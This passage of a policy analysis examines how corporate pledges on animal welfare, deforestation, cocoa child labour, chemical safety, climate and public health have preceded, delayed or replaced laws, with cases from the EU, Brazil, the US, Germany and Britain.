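The most serious threat in Congress to state farm animal laws concerns pork. The Save Our Bacon Act, which the House of Representatives included in its farm bill as Section 12006, would stop states from applying their housing standards to livestock raised in other states. California could still regulate its own pig farms, but it could no longer refuse pork from tightly confined pigs in Iowa. *Remove Section 12006 and Rep. Gosar's Amendment # 16 from Farm Bill*, a campaign page against the act, describes it as covering out-of-state meat producers. The version in the House's 2024 farm bill expressly excluded animals raised mainly for eggs. If the current text does too, state egg laws would survive even if the pork rules in the same ballot measures did not.

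In a statement carried by KFGO, a North Dakota radio station, the National Pork Producers Council warns of a "patchwork of state animal housing laws", an argument egg farmers made in 2011. The council had helped defeat the federal bill that would have given egg farmers a single standard. The change it now seeks would remove states' power over pork from other states without setting a national standard.

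The House passed its farm bill by 224 votes to 200 on 30 April 2026, according to the Office of Congresswoman McCollum (2026). The Senate Agriculture Committee left the override out of its draft, though Miller reported in *Daybreak Friday, June 26* that its chairman, John Boozman, was still optimistic that Congress would pass it that year. The committee failed to approve the draft on 6 August. The vote was 11 to 10 along party lines, according to the Office of Senator Hyde-Smith, and the dispute was over food aid rather than the override. The override's absence from the Senate draft is therefore weak evidence that senators had rejected it.

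In September the committee approved a bill, again without the override. Moynihan (2026), in *If the wrong bill passes, I could lose my market*, reports that at the end of November Congress had less than three weeks left to agree on a final version, which would need 60 votes in the Senate. Democrats take control of both chambers in January. Humane World for Animals, formerly the Humane Society, announced in *Major victory* that the act "has been defeated". That was premature, since on 4 December Wyant (2026), in *Clock is ticking on Farm Bill 2.0*, still listed livestock rules among the disputes holding up the bill.

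Some farmers now have a financial stake in the state laws. Joe Maxwell, a Missouri hog farmer who co-founded a group that opposes the override, told Moynihan that he earns about 5 per cent more for hogs sold in California than for those sold elsewhere. If Congress lets ordinary pork back into that market, the premium may disappear. Egg farmers who have paid $30 to $40 a hen to convert their barns would face the same problem if courts struck down the egg laws. Because food companies have missed their pledges, these farmers have little assurance that customers would keep paying for the change.

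## From timber and deforestation pledges to European Union law

The European Union has passed two laws against trade in goods linked to forest destruction, and company promises came before both. By the time it adopted the Timber Regulation in 2010, many large retailers already bought certified wood. The Deforestation Regulation of 2023 came after food companies had failed to keep a promise to end deforestation by 2020. In Brazil, soy traders kept a similar promise for nearly two decades, until state governments withdrew tax breaks from companies that took part.

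### How a boycott led to a label

In the 1980s, Friends of the Earth in Britain, the Rainforest Action Network in the United States and other groups urged people not to buy tropical timber. A boycott could backfire, because a forest that earns nothing from timber may be worth more to its owner as farmland. Shoppers also could not tell whether wood came from a well-managed forest.

Governments tried to act first. In 1992 Austria made labels compulsory on tropical timber. Malaysia and Indonesia, which exported such timber, objected that the rule did not cover European wood. They threatened to retaliate against Austrian goods, and Austria dropped the compulsory label the next year. At the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, also in 1992, governments failed to agree on a forest treaty and settled for principles with no legal force.

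Campaigners had more success with shops. After protests outside British home improvement stores, a group of companies including the chain B&Q promised the conservation group WWF that by 1995 they would buy wood only from well-managed forests. They needed a label they could trust, and in 1993 environmental groups, companies and community organisations founded the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) to provide one. Independent auditors check forests against the council's standards, which cover wildlife, workers and the rights of indigenous peoples. Each company that handles the wood on its way to the shop needs a separate "chain of custody" certificate, showing that it has tracked certified material.

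In 1999 the Rainforest Action Network won a pledge from Home Depot, the largest American home improvement chain, to stop selling wood from endangered forests and to favour certified wood. But most of the forest that the FSC has certified is in Europe and North America, although the boycotts began over tropical forests. Tropical producers had to change more to meet the standard, and many of their customers didn't ask for certification.

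### Why the first law required only legality

Certification first entered public policy through government purchasing. In 2000 Britain told its central departments to seek timber from legal and sustainable sources. Two years later Greenpeace activists occupied part of the Cabinet Office in London, where builders were fitting doors made of sapele, a tropical hardwood from Cameroon. Officials needed a way to check the timber they were buying, and certificates provided one.

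In 2004 the British government's advisers compared five certification schemes and accepted only two, including the FSC, as proof of sustainability. Two of the others tightened their rules and won acceptance the following year. The government had drawn on a private standard to write its purchasing rules, which then led competing schemes to raise their standards.

Purchasing rules cover only what governments buy. The European Commission's 2003 action plan on illegal logging aimed at the rest of the market. Under the plan, a producer country could agree to license its legal timber, and the EU would then turn away unlicensed timber from that country. Licensing was slow to start. The EU's auditors reported in 2015 that the EU had given about €300 million to 35 countries, none of which was yet issuing licences. Indonesia became the first in 2016. A country could also decline to sign, and illegal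 timber could reach Europe through a country without an agreement.

The Timber Regulation, number 995/2010, applied to timber from everywhere, starting in March 2013. It had three main parts.

1. Nobody could put illegally harvested timber on the EU market.
2. Whoever first sold timber in the EU had to find out where it came from, assess the risk that it was illegal and reduce that risk.
3. Companies further along the chain had to record whom they bought it from and sold it to.

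The Commission's 2008 proposal had not included an outright ban. The European Parliament insisted on one, with support from large retailers such as IKEA, Marks & Spencer and B&Q's owner, Kingfisher. These companies already checked much of their wood, so they stood to gain from a ban that raised their rivals' costs, although they also had their reputations to protect.

Campaigners had asked for sustainable timber, but the law required only that timber be legal. If a government licenses a company to clear 10,000 hectares of rainforest for a plantation, the timber from that land is legal, and a European importer could sell all of it. This weaker requirement won support because exporting countries could hardly object to Europe enforcing their own forest laws. The Austrian episode had shown what might happen to an importing country that set its own standard. Retailers' pledges avoided this diplomatic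 problem because shops are free to choose which wood they sell.

### What the Timber Regulation achieved

National authorities enforced the Timber Regulation unevenly. In 2017 the Commission warned Belgium that it was checking too few companies. The same year, in the first British prosecution, a court fined a furniture company £5,000 over a sideboard from India. If an importer faces a one in 100 chance of a fine that size, the expected cost of ignoring the law is £50.

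In 2016 a Swedish court ruled against a company that had imported teak from Myanmar, finding that documents from the state timber enterprise were not enough because the company could not trace the wood to where it was logged. Authorities in other countries took a similar view of Myanmar teak. These decisions gave importers a reason to ask for better records, which certification schemes had long required.

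The Commission reviewed the law in 2021 and concluded that it had improved how some countries governed their forests but had not met its goal of curbing illegal logging and the trade in illegal timber. The Commission also found legality too narrow a test, since much deforestation is legal. The law did not cover beef, soy, palm oil or cocoa, although farming clears far more forest than logging does.

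### The promises for 2020

Campaigners had already pressed companies about farm products. To draw attention to the palm oil that Nestlé bought, Greenpeace released a video in March 2010 in which an office worker opens a KitKat and bites into an orangutan's finger. Within two months Nestlé promised to remove deforestation from its supply chains. Later that year the Consumer Goods Forum, an association of about 400 retailers and manufacturers, pledged to help reach zero net deforestation by 2020. In 2014 governments and companies endorsed the same deadline for palm oil, soy, beef and paper in the New York Declaration on Forests.

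By 2019 they were clearly going to miss it. Between 2014 and 2018 the world lost about 26 million hectares of tree cover a year, 43 per cent more than the annual average from 2001 to 2013. Fires and logging caused some of the loss, so companies' broken promises account for only part of it.

The pledges failed partly because too few buyers took part. Suppose a region produces 100 tonnes of soy, 20 of them on newly cleared land. If buyers of 60 tonnes insist on soy from old fields, they can get all of it from the other 80 tonnes, and the remaining customers will take the soy from cleared land. The committed buyers can keep their pledge without changing what farmers do, unless they want more than 80 tonnes. Many companies also did not know which farms supplied them, so they could not tell whether they were keeping their pledges.

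In its November 2021 impact assessment for the new law, the Commission used this record to argue that voluntary commitments and private certification had not stopped deforestation linked to European consumption, and that binding rules were therefore necessary. The European Parliament had asked for such a law in October 2020. Campaign groups mobilised most of the roughly 1.2 million responses to the Commission's public consultation.

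Supporters of a deforestation law argued that companies had failed to change, whereas supporters of laws on cage-free eggs and microbeads could point to companies that had already changed. The deadline in the deforestation pledge helped the argument because it gave officials a date on which to judge the pledge.

### What the Deforestation Regulation requires

The Deforestation Regulation (2023/1115) covers cattle, cocoa, coffee, palm oil, soy, wood and rubber, and many products made from them. The European Commission's *Simplification review on the Regulation (EU) 2023/1115* (2026) cites research finding that these seven commodities caused more than 4 million hectares of deforestation a year between 2015 and 2020, about 70 per cent of all deforestation caused by farming.

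Companies may sell these goods in the EU, or export them, only if the goods were produced in line with local law and on land that was not deforested after 31 December 2020. The cutoff applies even if the clearing was legal. The regulation therefore restores part of what campaigners had wanted from the timber law. Private schemes had earlier versions of most of its requirements.

| | Deforestation Regulation | Earlier version |
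|---|---|---|
| Cut-off date | 31 December 2020 | 2006, later 2008, in Brazil's soy pact; 1994 for plantations under the FSC's original rules |
| Location | Coordinates of every plot, with a full outline for most plots over 4 hectares | Satellite checks of soy farms in the Amazon |
| Tracking | No mixing with goods of unknown origin | FSC chain of custody, although many schemes for farm goods allowed mixing |
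| Proof | A due diligence statement filed in an EU database before sale | Due diligence under the Timber Regulation, with nothing to file |
| Penalty | A maximum fine of at least 4 per cent of EU turnover, and confiscation | Loss of a certificate or a customer |

A company with EU sales of €500 million could thus face a fine of €20 million or more. Even a 1 per cent chance of a €20 million fine is an expected cost of €200,000. Authorities must also check a minimum share of companies each year, from 1 per cent for goods from low-risk countries to 9 per cent for goods from high-risk ones. This minimum is meant to prevent the neglect that weakened the Timber Regulation.

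Unlike private schemes, the law requires a company to trace even certified goods and holds it liable if the certificate is wrong. The company may still use the certificate as evidence when it assesses risk. Some companies and certification bodies had wanted certified goods to get easier treatment.

The Commission had to build some of the tools itself, including a world map of forests in 2020, accurate to 10 metres. Producer countries have built others. The Commission's review cites a count of more than 60 government initiatives linked to the law in at least 25 countries, including a system in Ghana that connects registered cocoa farms to export records. The Commission is defending its own law in this review, and some of these countries might have built such systems anyway, but private schemes had rarely led governments to build them.

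### The companies for and against delay

The regulation was due to apply at the end of 2024. The EU postponed it by a year in December 2024, and by another year in December 2025.

Opponents included European farmers and forest owners, American paper producers, and the governments of several exporting countries. Some EU governments, led by Austria and Luxembourg, also wanted lighter requirements. During the first postponement, the European Parliament voted to add a class of "no risk" countries whose products would face almost no checks, but dropped it in negotiations with the member states. The Commission justified the second delay mainly by arguing that the number of filings might overload its database.

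In 2019 the chocolate makers Mars and Mondelēz and the cocoa processor Barry Callebaut joined campaign groups in calling for EU due diligence rules on cocoa. In 2025 Mondelēz asked for another delay to the EU's deforestation law, while Nestlé, Ferrero and the commodity trader Olam Agri opposed one. A delay hurts companies that have already mapped their suppliers' farms, because competitors can put off the same expense. But a company that supports a law in principle may still not be ready when it takes effect, or may find that compliance costs more than it expected.

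The December 2025 amendments also cut the paperwork. The company that first puts goods on the market now files the statement, and companies further along the supply chain mostly keep records. Small growers in low-risk countries file a simplified declaration. The Commission estimates that all the changes since 2023, together with new guidance, will cut annual compliance costs by about 75 per cent. In May 2026 it decided not to propose further amendments to the law itself.

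The Commission did change the list of products. *EU Deforestation Regulation* (2026), by the law firm Linklaters, describes a July 2026 measure that removes leather and retreaded tyres and adds soluble coffee and some palm oil products from the end of 2027. Parliament and the member states could veto the measure but not amend it. The forest campaign group Fern attacked the exemption for leather in *Commission rules out re-opening EUDR but drops leather*. Cattle cause about 59 per cent of the deforestation linked to the seven commodities, according to the Commission's figures, although beef remains covered.

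On 30 October 2026 Euronews' *EU deforestation law faces enforcement test before kicking-in* (2026) reported that the rules were still due to apply on 30 December. Large and medium-sized companies and small timber firms must comply from that date, according to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Update on the EU Deforestation Regulation (EUDR)* (2026). Other small firms have until 30 June 2027. In early December 2026, three and a half years after the law entered into force, no company had yet had to comply. The Timber Regulation had continued to cover wood, but nothing binding had yet replaced the failed pledges on soy, palm oil and cocoa.

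### Brazil's Soy Moratorium

The most effective deforestation pledge never became law. In April 2006 Greenpeace published an investigation that traced soy from cleared Amazon land to chicken sold by McDonald's in Europe. McDonald's and other buyers pressed their suppliers, and in July the main traders in Brazil, including Cargill and Bunge, agreed not to buy soy grown on newly deforested Amazon land. The pact later became permanent, with its cut-off date moved to July 2008. Brazil's federal government only endorsed it.

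The traders handled about 90 per cent of the soy from the region, so a farmer who cleared forest had few other buyers. In the example with 100 tonnes, the traders would have wanted 90, more than the old fields could supply. The share of new soy fields in the Brazilian Amazon that replaced forest fell from nearly 30 per cent before the pact to about 1 per cent by 2014.

That drop does not show how much forest the pact saved, because farmers could plant soy on old pasture while ranchers cleared new land. The government also policed illegal clearing better in the same years. *Fim da Moratória da Soja pode acelerar desmatamento na Amazônia* (Gonçalves, 2026) reports that deforestation fell by 69 per cent in the monitored municipalities between 2009 and 2022, while the area planted with soy in the Amazon grew by 344 per cent. Those figures show that soy could expand with much less clearing, but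 they combine the effects of the pact and government action.

A study published in Science in July 2026 gives a better estimate. It found that the pact cut deforestation in areas at risk by 35 per cent in its first decade without hurting productivity, as Sá Pessoa (2026) reports in *Brazil Supreme Court upholds laws that led to downfall of Amazon soy*. Soy growers dispute this. Repórter Brasil (2026) describes a study, backed by the growers' association Aprosoja, which concluded that the pact did not reduce deforestation in the Amazon. Academics who examined the study objected to its methods.

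Growers objected most to the pact's strictness. Brazilian law lets a landowner in the Amazon clear 20 per cent of a property. The owner of 1,000 hectares of forest could therefore legally clear 200 hectares for soy and then find that no major trader would buy the crop. Campaigners considered this the purpose of the pact, but growers thought private companies, under pressure from foreign customers, were taking away a right that Brazil's Congress had given them.

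### The tax law and the cartel case

State governments and Brazil's competition authority both acted against the pact. Mato Grosso, the largest soy-growing state, passed Law 12.709 in 2024, which denies tax incentives and public land to companies in agreements that limit farming beyond what the law requires. Rondônia passed a similar law. Cade, the competition authority, investigated the traders under anti-cartel laws.

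| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2024 | Justice Flávio Dino of the Supreme Court suspends the Mato Grosso law |
| April 2025 | Dino restores the part on tax incentives, with effect from 1 January 2026 |
| August 2025 | Cade's investigators order the traders to suspend the pact |
| September 2025 | Cade's tribunal puts off that order until 1 January 2026 |
| November 2025 | The Supreme Court freezes other cases about the pact |
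| January 2026 | The major traders withdraw |
| August 2026 | The Supreme Court upholds both the pact and the tax laws |

Fachin (2025), a justice of the Supremo Tribunal Federal, Brazil's Supreme Court, explains in his vote that the rulings on the tax law come from a case the Communist Party of Brazil brought. Dino first suspended the law partly because it used tax as a punishment and put companies that had joined the pact at a disadvantage, according to a summary by Justice Dias Toffoli in the court's records. Defenders of the law replied that it did not stop any company from joining a pact and only set conditions for public benefits, an argument recorded in the court's papers on Dino's vote.

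The cartel case against the pledge rested on competing traders having jointly refused to buy from certain farmers. According to a speaker at a Senate hearing (Senado Federal, *Notas Taquigráficas*, 2026), Cade objected to the conditions the traders imposed on purchases and to their exclusion of suppliers. A single trader could have refused the same soy without raising this issue, but that would have saved little forest because the farmer could have sold to another trader.

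Cade's *Ata de Sessão de Julgamento* (2025), the minutes of its tribunal, shows that a majority outvoted both the president and the member in charge of the case over the delay. The traders' association, Abiove, then asked the Supreme Court to halt proceedings in lower courts and agencies (Supremo Tribunal Federal, 2025). The freeze that followed stopped Cade's order before it took effect.

The tax law took effect on 1 January, and the traders left the same month. The timing suggests that losing the tax incentives mattered more than the cartel case, though the investigation was still open. In February, Chandrasekhar (2026) wrote in *Sustainable soy* that both threatened the companies. Competition would also have made it hard to stay, because any trader that left could keep its tax incentives and offer farmers a better price than those that remained.

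The Supreme Court first sent the cases on the state laws to conciliation for 90 days, according to Datagro, a farm consultancy. On 12 August 2026 the court ruled that the pact was constitutional and ended the court and administrative cases against it. Richter (2026), in *Maioria do Supremo decide validar Moratória da Soja*, reports that these included Cade's cases. But the court let states go on denying tax incentives to companies that take part in the pact. Dino argued that states are as free to choose whom they subsidise as companies are to choose whose soy they buy.

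Three justices thought that Cade should judge the pact, according to *STF valida moratória da soja* (Macia, 2026). Edson Fachin, the court's president, would have struck down the tax restrictions because they penalise companies for protecting the environment more than the law requires.

The ruling did not revive the pact. Sá Pessoa notes that Abiove welcomed the ruling but referred to the moratorium in the past tense, while growers in Mato Grosso promised to fight any agreement that recreated it. On 30 November, *Fim de "moratória da soja" ameaça a Amazônia* (Garattoni, 2026) still described the pact as abandoned.

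The Science study estimates that its end could cause up to 1.4 million hectares of deforestation in a decade, or 140,000 hectares a year. The European Commission expects its regulation to prevent about 208,000 hectares a year across all seven commodities worldwide. The forecasts use different methods, and the Brazilian one is an upper limit, but they suggest that the loss of one pledge could offset much of the reduction in deforestation that the European law is meant to achieve.

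The regulation can replace only part of the pact, because traders can send Europe the soy from old fields and sell the rest elsewhere, including to China, which buys more Brazilian soy than any other country. Traders could do much the same when only some companies had made pledges for 2020.

A Brazilian law with the same cut-off date would have bound every buyer and removed the complaint about a cartel, because buyers would not have needed an agreement with their competitors. But Congress, where farming interests are strong, would have had to pass it. Campaigners may have pursued the pledge because they could not get that law passed, so the pledge's collapse does not show that they should have gone to Congress instead.

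Competition law can threaten pledges elsewhere too. In 2015 the Dutch competition authority objected to an agreement among supermarkets, farmers and meat processors to sell only chickens raised to a higher welfare standard. It estimated that shoppers were willing to pay an extra 82 cents a kilo for the improvements, but that the improvements would cost them €1.46. The supermarkets then raised their standards separately, and by 2020 the authority found that their chickens were raised to a higher standard than the agreement would have required. The supermarkets could act separately because each could advertise better chicken to its own customers, whereas soy traders sell a bulk crop that few shoppers see.

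### Whether certification delayed the law

Critics of certification argue that it gave governments an excuse to leave forests to the market. Seventeen years passed between the founding of the FSC and the Timber Regulation, and customers who saw a label on their garden furniture may have thought the problem was solved.

Certification is unlikely to explain the slow start, because Austria had given up its compulsory label, and governments had failed to agree on a treaty, before the FSC existed. The obstacles to a law would have been the same without the FSC. Certification may still have reduced pressure for a law in later years, but nobody has been able to measure that.

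There is a stronger case that the 2020 pledges delayed regulation. The Commission's review cites a 2013 analysis of how EU consumption affects forests, so officials had evidence of the problem eight years before they proposed a law. In 2015 several European governments, including Germany, France and the Netherlands, treated the companies' pledge as policy by signing a declaration in Amsterdam that supported the 2020 goal. The Commission announced in 2019 that it would consider new laws, so the pledges might have delayed action by up to six years. The delay was probably shorter, since no majority for a law had formed by 2013 and the Timber Regulation had only just begun to apply.

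Private schemes supplied much of what the laws later used, though the evidence is stronger for some parts than others. British officials relied directly on certificates for their purchasing rules. The soy traders had shown that buyers could use satellite images to enforce a cut-off date across a large region, which made it harder to argue in 2021 that such a rule was impractical. But the idea of a ban on illegal timber came from governments, and the United States had passed one in 2008. The EU refused to accept private certificates as a substitute for its own checks.

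## Pledges that delayed or replaced a law

In 2001 American chocolate companies faced a bill about child slavery on the farms that grew their cocoa. They signed a voluntary agreement, and the Senate never took up the bill. The agreement has so far replaced a law, as the United States still has none. European carmakers also made a pledge when a law was in prospect, but it only delayed the law. They missed their target, and the European Union legislated in 2009.

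A legislature can always act later, so a pledge that seems to have replaced a law may only have delayed it for a long time. A long delay still matters to the people the law would protect. A child who was ten and working on a cocoa farm in 2001 is now 35, too old to be protected by a child labor law.

### The vote for a slavery-free label

In June 2001 the Knight Ridder newspapers reported that traffickers were selling or tricking boys, some as young as 11, into slavery on farms in Ivory Coast, which grew more than 40 per cent of the world's cocoa. Eliot Engel, a Democratic congressman from New York, responded with an amendment to a farm spending bill. According to *Bill Summary & Status for the 107th Congress*, the amendment gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) $250,000 to develop a label for chocolate made without child slave labour. AlterNet's *Slavery Free Chocolate?* (2002) compares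 the idea to the "dolphin-safe" labels on tuna. The Congressional Record (2001) shows that the amendment failed on a voice vote on 28 June but passed 291 to 115 in a recorded vote.

Although the amendment would not have banned any chocolate, companies feared that shoppers would ask whether slaves had produced the cocoa in a bar without the label. The Chocolate Manufacturers Association hired two former Senate majority leaders, the Republican Bob Dole and the Democrat George Mitchell, to lobby against it. The association argued that a label could lead to a boycott of Ivorian cocoa, which would hurt the many farmers who did not use slaves. Traders also mixed beans from different farms, so manufacturers could not tell which farms their beans came from.

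Tom Harkin, a Democratic senator from Iowa, said he might propose a harsher measure that would cut off farm subsidies to the cocoa industry and stop the government from buying its products.

### How the pledge replaced the bill

The best evidence that the cocoa industry made a pledge in exchange for avoiding a law comes from Senator Tom Harkin. In *Ending the Worst Forms of Child Labor and Forced Labor* (Harkin, 2002), he told the Senate that he and Senator Herb Kohl had given notice that they might offer their own amendment in September 2001. He had told the companies at their first meeting that "to avoid Senate legislation" they had to commit to a plan with deadlines, and then persuade unions, campaigners and governments to join it. The industry signed the agreement, now known as the Harkin–Engel Protocol, on 19 September.

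Other accounts agree with Harkin's, though he had reason to present the deal as a victory. A news report from the summer of 2001, preserved in CorpWatch's *Chocolate Firms Fight 'Slave Free' Labels*, described the manufacturers' association as working with Harkin to prevent any legislation. Salaam-Blyther, Hanrahan and Cook (2005), in *Child Labor in West African Cocoa Production*, a briefing for Congress, wrote that no senator introduced a companion to Engel's measure "in part because" of the negotiations.

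Peter McAllister, who later ran the foundation the industry set up under the protocol, said companies were "desperate" to avoid the law and promised more than they could deliver. An executive told him they would have signed even a nuclear non-proliferation treaty. *Much of the chocolate you buy starts with child labor*, the Daily Herald's reprint of a Washington Post investigation, reports both remarks.

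Two trade associations signed the protocol, and the heads of eight companies, including Hershey, Mars and Nestlé's American chocolate business, added their personal support. The first five of its six steps were mostly statements, advisory groups and the new foundation. In the sixth, the industry promised that by 1 July 2005 it would develop and apply voluntary standards for publicly certifying that cocoa came from farms free of the "worst forms of child labor". The term is the International Labour Organization's, and covers slavery, trafficking and dangerous work.

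The companies' 2005 deadline was for certification, although many later accounts say that they promised to end child labour by then. The protocol gave the industry four years to do roughly what the House had wanted the FDA to do in one, and it set no penalty for failure.

### Four deadlines

| Deadline | What the industry had promised | Result | Next promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2005 | Certification standards for the whole industry | Pilot projects in Ivory Coast and Ghana | Certification covering half of the two countries' cocoa areas by July 2008 |
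| July 2008 | Certification covering half of the cocoa areas | Surveys covering half of output, with independent checks unfinished | Independently checked certification across both countries by the end of 2010 |
| End of 2010 | Certification across both countries | Missed | A 70 per cent cut in the worst forms of child labour by 2020 |
| 2020 | The 70 per cent cut | Child labour more common than in 2008–09 | |

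The meaning of certification changed. Harkin's chief negotiator, William Goold, said that everyone in the room in 2001 understood it to mean a label for consumers. By 2008 it meant a survey of child labour. In a joint statement with the industry, Harkin and Engel (2008) accepted that this was "not the same as product certification". A shopper could in principle learn from the survey how common child labour was in Ghana, but not whether a child had helped to make a particular chocolate bar.

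The 70 per cent target came from a September 2010 agreement, the *Framework of Action to Support Implementation of the Harkin-Engel Protocol*, in which the industry committed $7 million over five years. The US Department of Labor committed $10 million.

Congress could have revived the bill each time the industry missed a deadline, and Harkin reportedly warned in 2005 that it might. But in their 2005 *Joint Statement from U.S. Senator Tom Harkin, Representative Eliot Engel*, Harkin and Engel expressed disappointment and agreed to a new date, and Engel said he was "comfortable" that the industry was committed.

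One reason may be that the threat of a law had weakened. In the summer of 2001 Harkin's party, the Democrats, controlled the Senate, and he chaired its agriculture committee. By 2005 the Republicans controlled both chambers. That can't be the whole explanation, because the Democrats had won both back by the time the industry missed its 2008 deadline. By then the news reports that had alarmed the House were seven years old, and the two lawmakers most likely to propose a bill had put their names to the pledge instead.

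Glachant's model of non-binding agreements assumes that officials can still ask for a law after a firm breaks an agreement. In the cocoa case they could, but they would have had to rebuild the 2001 congressional majority from scratch. Campaigners complained in the International Labor Rights Forum's *Cocoa Industry Fails to Deliver on July 1, 2008 Child Labor Commitments* that the protocol had been weakened as well as extended. Bloomberg Government's *Halloween Candy No Treat for African Kids Harvesting Cocoa* still describes the 2001 agreement as Congress's most recent involvement in the issue.

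### What the 2020 survey found

NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, surveyed farming households in the cocoa areas of Ivory Coast and Ghana for the US Department of Labor. Its report, *Child Labor in Cocoa Production in Côte d'Ivoire and Ghana*, found that 45 per cent of children in these households did child labour in cocoa in 2018–19, up from 31 per cent ten years earlier. That was about 1.56 million children, according to Fortune (2020). The share doing hazardous work, such as using sharp tools or carrying heavy loads, rose from 30 to 43 per cent. A 70 per cent cut would have lowered it to about 9 per cent.

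Cocoa production in the two countries grew by 62 per cent over the same decade, which created more work for adults and children. The rates were stable in the second half of the decade even as production kept growing, and NORC's *Increase In Hazardous Child Labor In Cocoa Production* (2020) interpreted this as a sign that efforts to reduce hazardous work might be succeeding.

Some of those efforts succeeded. In Ivorian communities that received several kinds of help at once, the rate of child labour was about 17 percentage points lower than in similar communities. School supplies alone made no measurable difference. The companies had spent more than $150 million on the problem in 18 years. That is about $8 million a year, or a little over $5 for each child in the survey's estimate. The industry's annual sales were about $103 billion.

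The survey did not cover slavery, forced labour or trafficking, which were the subject of Engel's label. Most of the children it counted were working for their own parents. A separate 2018 survey, led by a Tulane University researcher, estimated that at least 16,000 children on West African cocoa farms were forced to work by someone other than a parent. So although the NORC figures show that the industry missed its 2020 target, they cannot show whether a slavery-free label would have worked.

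Europe's deforestation rules are the nearest thing to a law on cocoa so far. They cover the crop and also require farms to obey local labour laws.

### Responsible Care

In December 1984 a gas leak from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, an American trade body, found that the public trusted its members about as much as it trusted tobacco firms. In 1988 the association adopted Responsible Care, a set of codes on health, safety and pollution that had begun in Canada, and required every member to sign up. Thomas Lyon, an economist who helped develop the first model of forestalling, wrote in the magazine Regulation (2003) that a main aim of the programme was to forestall "excessive government intervention". He quotes a former president of the association who called it "the industry's franchise to operate".

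King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, with non-members. They used the toxic release figures that American factories had to publish, covering about 3,600 factories from 1987 to 1996. Firms that polluted more for their size and type of business were more likely to be members, and after the programme began, members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox attributed this to the lack of penalties, which let firms share in the industry's better reputation without doing the work.

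Responsible Care did not prevent the laws that Bhopal had made likely. Congress made factories report their toxic releases in 1986, before the American programme existed, and added rules on preventing chemical accidents in 1990. The programme may have slowed or softened other rules, but no bill from those years clearly failed because of it.

A later bill is a better candidate for a law delayed by a pledge. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Senator Jon Corzine proposed making chemical plants assess their security and consider safer chemicals. A Senate committee approved the bill unanimously in July 2002. The association, by then the American Chemistry Council, had added a security code to Responsible Care the month before, and it lobbied against the bill. Several senators withdrew their support and the bill died. About four years later, in October 2006, Congress passed a weaker law that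 gave the government power over plant security but did not let it require any particular measure, such as switching to a safer chemical.

### The German climate declaration

In the early 1990s the German government was preparing a rule that would have made factories recover waste heat, and was considering an energy tax. In March 1995 the main industry associations promised to try to cut their carbon dioxide emissions per unit of output or energy by up to 20 per cent from 1987 levels by 2005. They strengthened the promise a year later. In return, the government put the heat rule aside and agreed to rely on the promise first. It also said it would try to spare the participants from any new energy tax.

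The industry met its target comfortably, but a target per unit of output does not limit total emissions. If emissions per tonne of steel fall by 20 per cent while production rises by 25 per cent, total emissions stay the same. The starting year also made the target easier to meet, because the baseline included inefficient East German factories, many of which closed after reunification in 1990 for reasons unrelated to the climate.

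The energy tax took effect in April 1999, four years after the declaration. By then, a coalition of Social Democrats and Greens had replaced the government that accepted the declaration. Manufacturers paid only a fifth of the standard rate. The heat rule was never adopted.

### The carmakers' agreement

In 1996 European environment ministers set a goal for new cars of 120 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre by 2005, or 2010 at the latest. The average new car in 1995 emitted about 186 grams. In July 1998 the European carmakers' association promised an average of 140 grams by 2008, and Japanese and Korean makers soon promised the same by 2009. The European Commission accepted these pledges and said it would propose a law if the carmakers failed to meet them.

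The agreement included an interim target of 165 to 170 grams for 2003. Carmakers met it, which made the pledge seem on track even though most of the cut was still to come. The average in 2008 was about 154 grams, so they had achieved roughly 70 per cent of the promised cut.

The Commission had already given up on the pledge by then. It announced in February 2007 that it would legislate, and the EU adopted a regulation in April 2009. The regulation set a limit of 130 grams for the average new car, which took full effect in 2015, and fined manufacturers for every gram above their own target.

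Official emissions from new cars fell by about 2.5 grams a year under the pledge and by nearly 5 grams a year between 2008 and 2015. The law explains only part of the faster decline, because several countries also began taxing cars by their emissions and manufacturers got much better at lowering their laboratory test results. By 2015 new cars emitted about 40 per cent more on the road than in the test, a far larger gap than in 2001.

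### The Responsibility Deal

In March 2011 the British government launched the Public Health Responsibility Deal, which invited companies in England to choose from a list of pledges on food, alcohol, exercise and health at work. Ministers preferred this to new regulation. Six health organisations, including the British Medical Association, refused to sign the alcohol part because they thought it put the industry's interests first.

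The health department paid for an independent evaluation by the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine. The researchers found that many of the measures companies listed were already under way when they signed. Most of the alcohol pledges were about providing information and raising awareness, which does little to change how much people drink, and none involved raising prices.

The main law being considered was a minimum price for alcohol. The government announced one for England in March 2012, then shelved it in July 2013 and asked the industry to do more voluntarily. England still has no minimum price, while Scotland's parliament passed one in 2012 that took effect in 2018, after the whisky industry lost a long court case.

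Calorie labelling was also a voluntary pledge for years before it became law. From 2011, restaurant chains could promise to put calorie counts on their menus. In 2021 the government made this compulsory for large businesses in England, starting in April 2022.

The Deal also replaced an earlier voluntary programme that had worked better. From 2003 the Food Standards Agency, a regulator, had set salt targets and pressed manufacturers to meet them. Laverty and colleagues (2019) found that men's salt intake fell by 0.20 grams a day each year before the Deal and by 0.11 grams afterwards, with a similar slowdown among women. They estimated that the slowdown led to about 9,900 extra cases of heart disease and stroke by 2017. Salt intake might have fallen more slowly anyway, once manufacturers had made the easy changes. But the comparison shows that how well pledges work depends considerably on who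 sets the targets and checks that they are met.

### Fewer inspections

A pledge can also affect how strictly officials apply existing laws. Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, found that regulators inspected companies less often after the companies joined the Environmental Protection Agency's 1991 programme on 17 toxic chemicals. The participants' pollution also fell, although researchers disagree about how much of the drop the programme caused.

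Whether fewer inspections do harm depends on how the agency uses the visits it saves. Suppose an agency inspects 100 factories once every two years, which takes 50 visits a year. If 40 factories join a voluntary programme and the agency inspects them half as often, it saves 10 visits a year. It could use those visits to inspect the other 60 factories, which probably need them more. If it cuts its budget instead, it makes only 40 visits a year, and only the factories that joined benefit.

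This kind of softening is harder for campaigners to notice than a failed bill, because no vote is held and the text of the law stays the same. The softening also gives a company a reason to make a pledge when no new law is expected.

### How many years the pledges cost

The time between a pledge and a law is the longest delay that the pledge could have caused. The real figure is smaller, because a law takes time to pass and might have failed. A rough estimate is

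expected delay = chance of a law without the pledge × years by which it would have come sooner.

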